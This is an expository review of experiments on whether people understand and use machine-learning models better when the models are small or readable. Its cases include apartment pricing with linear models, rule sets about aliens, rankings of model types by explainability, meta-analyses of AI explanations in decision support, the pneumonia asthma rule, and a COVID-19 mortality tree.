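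Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, show how much the difficulty for a computer can differ from the difficulty for a human reader. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that when features can take any numerical value, finding the fewest changes that would alter a prediction takes polynomial time if the curves are splines (smooth pieces joined together), but is NP-complete if a small neural network produces each curve. A loan officer who looks at the plotted curves may see no difference between the two models. If each feature has only a few possible values, the difference in difficulty for the computer disappears.

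An explanation can also be hard to find but easy to understand. A computer might need years to prove that two facts about an applicant settle a network's decision, but the applicant could understand the result in seconds. Conversely, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a linear model with 10,000 features, but few people will be able to use that reason if it contains 4,000 of them.

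## Experiments that change the size of a model or explanation

An experiment that changes only a model's size could test whether people can use smaller models more easily. Such an experiment is hard to design because a smaller model usually makes different predictions too, and that difference alone may change how much people trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by giving people the same predictions and changing only what they saw of the model.

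### Guessing apartment prices

The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and maintenance fee. The model's presentation varied in two ways:

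- It used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.
- Participants saw either its coefficients (the weight on each fact) or only its prediction.

The small model added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The larger model kept these two weights and added weights for the other six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions were the same to the nearest $100,000 for all but one of the test apartments. If people who saw the small model behaved differently on those apartments, the quality of its advice could not be the reason.

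The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the guess about it and *e* the person's own estimate, then

simulation error = |*m* − *g*| and deviation = |*m* − *e*|.

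Someone who guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million and then settles on their own estimate of $1.1 million has a simulation error of $200,000 and a deviation of $100,000. Simulation error measures simulatability directly, and deviation measures how closely people follow the model.

As the researchers had predicted, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients had the lowest simulation error. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have made their predictions more accurate, since the model alone was more accurate on average than the people using it. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's predictions deviated from the model's, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small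 one is possible.

Seeing all eight coefficients apparently left people worse off than not seeing inside the model at all. People who saw them made the largest errors, both in simulating the model and in pricing the apartments, and strayed furthest from its predictions. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

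### Why visible coefficients hid a mistake

The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people with a black box. The researchers knew the real sale price of another apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients made larger errors on it than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

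This result is surprising because a common argument for readable models is that users such as loan officers can catch their mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have given people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess about the model's prediction, which was already on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had entered a figure that was too high. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they had entered a lower figure, which happened to help them.

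In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |*m* − first estimate|.

The measure of how far people follow the model is 0 for someone who ignores its prediction, 1 for someone who adopts it and 0.5 for someone who settles halfway between it and their own estimate. Again, the small visible model had no significant advantage over the large black box. But people who saw coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may have noticed each apartment's layout because they had to price it first, and the number on the screen was now their own estimate.

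The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to separate these explanations. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, removing that anchor. Half of the participants were told in red text that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this message, people who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the bad predictions than people who did not. With the message, the difference disappeared for the apartment from the earlier experiments. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Overload therefore probably explains at least part of the effect, although the researchers did not directly measure what people looked at.

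The message that helped was about the apartment, not the model. Yet the model's two coefficients were very useful to the researchers, who designed the strange apartments by noticing how much the model added to the predicted price for an extra bathroom. The coefficients helped people who were looking for faults in the model but hindered people who were pricing apartments, as we would expect on the task view.

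A defender of the complexity view could reply that the small visible model was the most interpretable one throughout, and that interpretability doesn't always improve decisions. That is consistent with the results, but it means giving up the prediction that people will do better with smaller models on almost any task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could flag unusual cases and hide a model's coefficients until someone asks for them.

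The experiments covered one kind of model and one subject, and some details of the models may have affected the results. People using the two-feature model could see six facts that it did not use, and may have thought it crude. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which makes sense statistically but may have looked like an error.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

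The apartment experiments compared only two sizes. A group at Harvard and Google separately varied several kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 for a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

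The rules described what food or medicine suited various aliens. Participants could not know anything about aliens, so their answers had to come from the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, to control three things:

- **Length:** the number of lines, from 2 to 10, and the number of terms in each line's conclusion.
- **New concepts:** how many combinations of conditions a reader had to process as a unit. In one rule set, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and a later line depends on whether the alien is windy. Some versions gave the concept a name like this, and others wrote out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied.
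- **Repetition:** how many lines mentioned the same condition.

Narayanan and colleagues asked people only to check whether a recommendation agreed with the rules (verification). Lage and colleagues added a simulation task, in which people worked out a recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong, or the reverse.

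The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine versions of the experiment.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 | +1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 to 1.7 | +1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 | +5.9 to 6.0 |
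| One more repetition | +2.1 to 2.4 | +0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. In the later study, one more concept took about as long to process as five or six more lines, but in the earlier study it took only about as long as one and a half to two, so the exact ratio depends on the set-up. The comparison also somewhat favours long rule sets, because the researchers made sure that people needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas a reader can skip lines that don't apply.

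People were faster when the rules spelled each concept out than when they gave it a name, possibly because they could then find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. The researchers had expected names to save time, since people can hold more in memory when they group it into meaningful units, as when they remember "CIAFBINSA" as CIA, FBI and NSA. Familiarity may matter too, since describing an alien as "windy" is arbitrary. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes worked through a program faster when it used intermediate concepts they could recognise.

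These results weaken the case for measuring interpretability by counting rules. A developer can often shorten a rule set by defining new features; in the car data, constructed features cut the number of rules by almost two-thirds. But each new feature may be another concept for the reader to learn, so the shorter set could be slower to use. Lage and colleagues also point out that researchers have put much effort into keeping rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition, the type of complexity that slowed people least.

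Complexity had little effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly made them slower. In the earlier study, accuracy seemed if anything to rise slightly with the number of new concepts, perhaps because the new concepts made people think more carefully.

People also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and made more mistakes on them. A refused applicant who asks what would have changed the decision is asking a counterfactual question. But the different kinds of complexity had similar relative effects in all three tasks, and in both the food and medicine versions. This is some of the best experimental support for the complexity view, which implies that rankings of models should not change with the user's purpose.

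The support is limited because the three tasks have a lot in common. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the study, notes that all of them are based on simulation. People who had to verify a recommendation or consider a change probably worked out the model's output first. None of the tasks required them to judge whether the model was right, which visible coefficients made harder in the apartment experiments. Lage and colleagues cite a study of this kind of judgement in clinical decision support, by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan. Overly detailed explanations increased users' trust but made them rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

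### Why earlier studies seem to conflict

Researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about size before these experiments. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, review the earlier evidence and argue that the conclusions conflict partly because the studies measured different things. They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. For example, a model that says temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is perfectly comprehensible but not plausible.

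Studies that measured performance mostly favour small models. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had business students classify cases, check statements about a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the study does not report whether the students knew the subject of the data, and that people who knew it might have coped better with the larger models.

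Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees with between 3 and 11 leaves. Participants had to classify a case, explain or validate a classification, or discover something from the tree. Tree size and shape mattered, but the most important factor was what the researchers call question depth, which is how far down the tree a person has to read to answer. This supports the distinction between the size of the bank's big tree and the length of one applicant's path. Question depth is also a compromise between the complexity view and the task view, since it counts only the parts of the model that the question involves.

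Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) instead showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students preferred larger models for a dataset on labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones for a less familiar dataset on contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought the extra steps and attributes might have helped students follow a decision when they already knew the subject. Piltaver and colleagues summarise the study differently, saying that greater complexity was associated with lower understandability. The two summaries could both be right if students preferred smaller models overall and the labour dataset was an exception, but the study is only weak evidence that larger models are generally easier to understand.

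In 1993 Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a statistical model that listed the weight of every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. The experts' knowledge may explain this preference, since someone who knows that a disease has many signs could doubt a rule that mentions only two of them.

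Some studies conflict for reasons other than the difference between performance and opinion. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage and colleagues mention a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system improved people's understanding of how it worked, not just their opinion of it. Lage and colleagues list other possible reasons why studies disagree, including differences in the models, tasks and subject areas. The Kulesza study may also differ because shortening an explanation by leaving things out can remove information people need. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem because their two models made nearly the same predictions.

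### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. Many of the rules came from algorithms that can produce either a short or a long rule for much the same cases. In data on mushrooms, for example, the rule "a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk, covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and also no edible ones.

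The researchers collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules. People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities. The rank correlations between length and plausibility were 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relationship. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four areas.

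Part of this preference may come from misunderstanding "and". Each "and" in a rule narrows the set of cases it covers, but in everyday speech "and" can widen a set, as in "I invited friends and colleagues". When the researchers repeated the experiment with people who had passed a test on the logical meaning of "and", the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. For rules about mushrooms, it fell only to 0.28, so something else must also make long rules convincing.

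People can also misjudge the evidence for a rule. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). Participants favoured rules with a higher percentage but gave no weight to the number of films, although a percentage based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995. Longer rules often have slightly higher percentages based on fewer cases, so people who judge rules this way would tend to prefer longer ones.

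A developer who chose explanations by popularity could therefore end up with longer ones that are no better supported. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) warns that users trust models more when the models match their expectations, so tests based on trust can reward an explanation for agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, even if it is less faithful to the model. Herman proposes that developers first produce the most faithful explanation they can in a readable form, and only then simplify it or adapt it to the user. That would at least show how much each change reduces faithfulness.

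People's opinions of a model sometimes match their performance with it. In the alien experiments, people rated rules as harder to use when they took longer to apply them. But they gave these ratings just after using the rules, and Lage and colleagues note that slow questions also lowered participants' hourly pay. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), by contrast, participants predicted a system's actions better from a tree but preferred a description in words. Someone who wants to know whether people can use a model should therefore observe how well they use it.

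### The people and models in these experiments

All of the models were small. The largest had eight features in the apartment experiments, ten lines plus a few definitions in the alien experiments, and eleven leaves in the study by Piltaver and colleagues. Trees learned from lending data, by comparison, can have hundreds of leaves. People will obviously struggle to simulate 5,000 rules, so the experiments are more informative about choices between models small enough to read. In those choices, saving a few lines may matter less than avoiding a new concept or flagging an unusual case.

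Most participants were lay people who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long over a question, leaving 367 of their 900 recruits. These exclusions removed people who were answering carelessly just to get paid, but probably also some who found the rules too hard. The results may therefore understate how much complexity hinders an ordinary applicant.

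The results may overstate the difficulty for an experienced loan officer, who can learn a score's weights by using it every day. There was a hint of this in a pilot for the apartment study's third experiment. People who had seen the small visible model on earlier apartments gave estimates for new ones that were unusually close to the model's predictions, even before they saw those predictions. They had apparently begun to price apartments using the model's weights. This would help an officer who needs to anticipate the model's predictions, but it may also make the officer less likely to notice when they are wrong.

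## Experiments that compare model types, explanations and tasks

People usually call linear models and decision trees interpretable, and neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) black boxes. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested these labels by checking whether people who work with both kinds of model understand the interpretable ones better. They found no significant advantage for the interpretable models.

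### Predicting the output and naming the most important feature

Bell and colleagues ran two online studies with 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education used models that predicted which students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. In the other, people who worked in real estate used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

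Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest. Some participants also got explanations of the forest from SHAP, a post-hoc tool that divides a prediction among the input features. For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one student or house and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. They then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

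The two categories did not differ significantly on either question in either study (*p* ranged from 0.087 to 0.296). Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing in both studies, and in the housing study they also felt they understood them less well.

Differences between individual models were larger. People were best at naming the most important feature with the linear regression or the forest with SHAP, and worst with the tree. They were best at predicting outputs with a random forest, without SHAP in the education study and with it in the housing study. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload people, since those who said they were confused did worse at predicting the output. But people who find a model hard to follow are also likely to say that it confuses them, so the extra information may not have caused their mistakes.

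Bell and colleagues also conclude that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the most explainable one. The best black box and the best interpretable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. The black boxes had a clear lead only in the housing study, when assessors could inspect just a quarter of the houses. Of the houses that the best black box ranked highest, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But participants used a different black box, a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

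### How people misread a decision tree

In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression said that a house's grade was the most important feature. With the tree, no feature got more than 30 of the 76 answers. People often chose the feature at the root, which is the tree's first question, or one near the bottom, even though the display also showed how important each feature was.

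The feature at the root need not be the most important, because a tree can test another feature many times. One common measure of importance adds up how much all the tests of a feature improve the predictions. Suppose the bank's tree first tests income, which prevents 40 errors, and later tests late payments on two branches, which prevents 30 errors each time. Late payments then score 60 and income 40, although the tree tests income for every applicant.

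Someone who picks the root may mean something else by "important", such as being used in every prediction. Bell and colleagues also admit that their question confused some people, because it showed them one student or house but asked about the whole model. Still, people can evidently see the whole tree and draw the wrong conclusion about it. For example, an auditor who finds age only near the bottom of a tree might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

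### Ratings of models and explanations

Textbooks and surveys often rank model types by how explainable they are. Linear regression usually comes first, followed by decision trees, support vector machines (which separate two classes with the widest possible margin), ensembles such as random forests, and deep neural networks. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested this ranking with people recruited as medical students. One group of 100 rated models that predicted heart disease from a table of patient records, and another of 101 rated models that detected tumours in brain scans. The table gives the median rating of each model's explanation, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

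| Model | Heart disease | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 |

The ratings fell into three groups rather than declining steadily. The two tree-based models were rated highest, linear regression and the support vector machine were in the middle, and the network came last. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, used four datasets and also found that the trade-off between performance and explainability was less gradual than people assume and depended on the situation.

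Surprisingly, a forest of 100 trees did nearly as well as a single tree. Herm and colleagues think this may be because they did not show people all the trees. The network came with no explanation, which probably accounts for its low rating. The ratings therefore seem to depend more on what people saw on the screen than on the models, and a developer can change what the screen shows without changing the model.

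In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues had 98 people rate explanations of the network for brain scans. Without an explanation, the network's median rating was again 2. It was 6 when the display highlighted the area of the scan that led to the result, and also 6 when it showed similar scans with their results. An explanation of how changes to the scan would alter the result got a median of 4, and one of the network's general logic got 3. All five types of explanation they tried were rated significantly higher than no explanation.

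These are opinions about explanations. Herm and colleagues did not measure whether people understood the models or worked better with them, and they did not tell participants how accurate the models were. On the brain scans, the linear regression was right only 44% of the time, while always answering "no tumour" would have been right 55% of the time. Participants still rated its explanation higher than the network, which was right 89% of the time.

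People's preferences can also differ without affecting what they learn. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people to act as managers of a bike-rental company and draw lessons from an additive model of demand. The researchers had prepared 92 versions of the model with similar accuracy, some with fewer features or smoother curves. For half of the participants, a program tailored the choice of version to each person. These participants ended up with different versions, but their conclusions were not significantly better than the other half's.

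### When weights help and when rules help

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested what people could do with two common kinds of explanation in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. Participants saw the weights of a linear model, the rules of a small decision tree, or a mixture that changed from trial to trial. The linear model and the tree approximated the network, and each agreed with it on 90% of the cases. The researchers labelled the two classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge of wine or mushrooms.

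The main study had 340 participants and 27,600 trials. People first predicted the network's outputs, and later tried to change an output by altering one feature. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. These were the clearest differences in how often they succeeded:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a wine, from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
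| Predict the output for a mushroom, with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Change the output for a wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the data. The wine data were closer to linear, while the mushroom data had less regular relationships, which suit a tree. But the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, so its smaller size may also have helped. With only two datasets, these causes are hard to separate.

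The researchers also varied size, using three or six non-zero weights and trees two or three questions deep. Size made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the complexity view, but the range was narrow, and the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test and might have benefited most from a smaller explanation.

Whether people had to work from memory mattered more. They predicted 74.8% of the wine outputs correctly when they could see the rules and 63.9% from memory. People shown weights did about as well from memory as with the weights visible. Using a tree from memory requires recalling its features, thresholds and branches in the right order, whereas with weights it is often enough to remember roughly which features raise or lower the output. The best explanation for a loan officer may therefore depend on whether they can keep the model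 on screen or have to remember it.

To explain such results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer simulation of how people use explanations. They based it on interviews with 24 students who thought aloud as they worked. The simulated person forgets things, makes mistakes and chooses between methods of reasoning according to

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × time taken,

where γ is the cost of each second. Suppose γ is 0.02. A method that is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds has a value of 0.75 − 0.22 = 0.53. One that is right 73% of the time and takes 9 seconds has a value of 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55, so the simulated person chooses the faster one.

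CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy closely, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points for predicting outputs and 5.5 for changing them. But the researchers had fitted its settings to the same participants' answers, so the close match does not show how well it would predict the results of a new experiment.

The simulation suggests why rules did so badly when people tried to change the output for a wine. Moving a feature across one of the tree's thresholds often failed to change the network's output, because the network's boundary was somewhere else. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases, but that didn't guarantee they would agree on cases people had altered. A bank that explained its network with a tree could mislead applicants in the same way, since someone might pay off enough debt to pass the tree's threshold and still be refused by the network.

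### Choosing the better of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked people to judge models instead of predicting their output. Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that estimated the price of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model's estimate and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world.

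Some charts showed ridge or lasso regression, which are linear models that keep the weights small. Lasso also sets some weights to zero. Other charts used SHAP to explain a more complex model. A fourth group saw random numbers as a placebo. The "sparse" version of the data added eight features to the original 19, most of them yes-or-no columns. The table shows how often people chose the better model.

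| Explanation | Original features | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the original features, no explanation did much better than chance. On the sparse version, SHAP did best and ridge regression did worse than the placebo. Dinu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the placebo's surprisingly high 60.2%. The display also showed each model's error on the listing, and the model with the smaller error was the better one in six of the ten sparse examples. People who saw the placebo's meaningless charts may have relied on these errors, while the ridge charts may have distracted people from them.

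Varying the number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no clear effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could simulate a two-feature model more easily than an eight-feature one. The two results are compatible, because people can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. Dinu and colleagues question whether simulatability is a good stand-in for interpretability in general. They shortened the charts without making the models smaller, so they did not test whether small models help. The task may also have been nearly impossible, since a few bars about one apartment reveal little about how a model will perform across a city.

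### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most experiments on explanations test whether they help people make better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of choices between two options, such as whether a review is genuine or fake. People who got an AI's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the prediction without an explanation. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, the smaller difference is 0.9 points.

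Even this figure may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from how they assigned people to groups, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Listing influential features, showing similar cases and describing what would change the output each had an average effect between −0.02 and 0.11.

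Haag's results are evidence against the view that explanations of black boxes improve decisions in general. They are weaker evidence about small models, because most of the studies used post-hoc explanations and the comparison was with the same kind of AI support without an explanation. Haag also left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, so the results do not show whether people understood the models better.

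The average effect can also be small even when effects in particular tasks are large. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts identified defective electronic products more precisely with an explained AI than with a black box, and spent about as long on each image. Other benefits are not measured by this kind of average. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, explaining an AI's overall logic helped people judge their own ability, which affected when they handed a task over to the AI.

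Explanations may also help only people who can find out when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams that got explanations but never learned the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Those that were also told the right answer after each case did 0.3 better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants such feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so something else about those 10 studies could explain the difference.

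### Could better tests favour simple models?

A defender of the complexity view can reply that these experiments gave small models little chance to show their advantages, and this is a fair criticism of the study by Bell and colleagues. Each participant answered each question only once per model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Every participant also saw which features mattered most to the model overall, and could read the answer to one of the two questions directly from the display. This was true even for the random forest, whose display marked more important features in darker colours, so the study's "black box" already came with an explanation. No real students or houses were at stake either, a weakness that studies of professionals at work can avoid.

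The defender can add that people may predict an output without knowing how it arises. Bell and colleagues accept this, and compare it to using a television without knowing how it produces a picture. Someone who knows only that late payments matter most would probably predict a refusal for anyone with three late payments, and so be wrong about the applicant who earns 70,000. Someone with the five weights could work out that the bank approves that applicant. An experiment with many such cases would test knowledge of the model much better than one with typical cases, and people given the five-feature score would probably do well in it.

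This reply explains why some experiments found no difference, but it explains less well why people sometimes did worse with a simple model or why the ranking changed. The people who misread the tree could see all of it. If they misread it because of the display or a lack of training, then a model's small size is not enough for people to understand it correctly. The ranking of weights and rules changed in an experiment that used the same procedure for both and gave each person many trials.

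The reply also makes interpretability depend partly on purpose because, as Zednik pointed out, not everyone who deals with a model needs to know how it produces its outputs.

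## Evidence from medicine, fraud detection and public services

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. A less accurate system had learned readable rules from the data, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

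The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

### What it took to spot the asthma rule

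The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they had no way to know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got more intensive care, and a network would recommend sending them home too. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

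This choice reduced predictive accuracy. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On another, the gap was only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues returned to this second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of additive model that has a separate curve for each of 46 features and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most of the networks' lead while remaining readable.

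The new model contained the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either problem, even though they had readable models. People who can read a model have a chance to find its flaws, but no one knows how many this model's readers missed.

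A reader can see the danger in the asthma rule only by knowing that asthma makes pneumonia worse and that the hospital plans to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. If the hospital instead wanted to forecast deaths among patients who get the usual care, the same rule would be accurate, and removing it would make the forecast worse. The case is therefore good evidence both for readable models and for judging interpretability by the task. Caruana (2017) similarly said in a talk that the aim was to make models "as intelligible as possible for task at hand".

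Repairing the model also takes outside knowledge. Setting the asthma term to zero would treat asthmatics as average patients, which still understates their risk. Doctors could redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but they would have to use their own judgment to decide how much, because withholding treatment from asthmatics to find out would be unethical.

Caruana and colleagues also apply the word "intelligible" to a far larger model, which uses more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they looked at only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. One patient had a 93% predicted probability of readmission, and the top term was having been an inpatient 40 times. The model is a black box if judged by its number of terms, but those terms are added together, so each patient's list is part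 of the actual calculation. The list meets the standard Rudin set for explanations, although six terms are far from the whole calculation.

### A small tree for COVID-19

In 2020, Li Yan and colleagues published a model that is much easier to follow, a single small decision tree that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 will die. They developed it from the blood samples of 485 patients in Wuhan. It uses three measurements: lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). According to *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction*, the tree was at least 90% accurate however many days remained before the patient died or recovered, and 94% accurate a week ahead.

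Researchers elsewhere soon tried the tree on their own patients. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues tested it in the Netherlands (*Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*, 2021), where it failed, according to *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*. Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues applied it to 120 patients in India (*Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, 2022). It correctly predicted whether they would die for 88% of them, but how severe their illness would be for only 65%.

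The Indian results do not clearly show how far the tree's accuracy fell. Bhatia and colleagues put its original accuracy at 81% for death and 100% for severity. This does not match other accounts, which describe the tree as predicting only death, so its poor result for severity may partly reflect its use for a different task. Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is when few patients die. In the original study's external test group, 13 of 110 patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 88% of the time.

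The tree also worked much better near the end of an illness. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses deaths or raises false alarms, was 0.97 one day before the outcome and 0.68 at 17 days. The original test of its consistency gave too much weight to the many samples from the last days. A hospital needs the prediction at admission, when it is harder to make. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* describes trees built for different stages of the illness, and the tree for patients' final samples was simpler than the one for their first samples. So a tree may be small partly because its builders chose an easy prediction task.

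A doctor could follow every step of the Wuhan tree without learning any of this. Clinicians could catch the asthma rule because it contradicted medical knowledge, but the Wuhan tree's main branch makes medical sense, since high lactate dehydrogenase does go with a higher risk of death. The doctor needed to know who the original patients were, when staff had taken their blood and how many had died. Grote's worry that an opaque model may fail in a new hospital therefore applies to transparent models too. A neural network trained on the same patients would probably have done no better abroad, so the tree's failure is not a reason to prefer black boxes.

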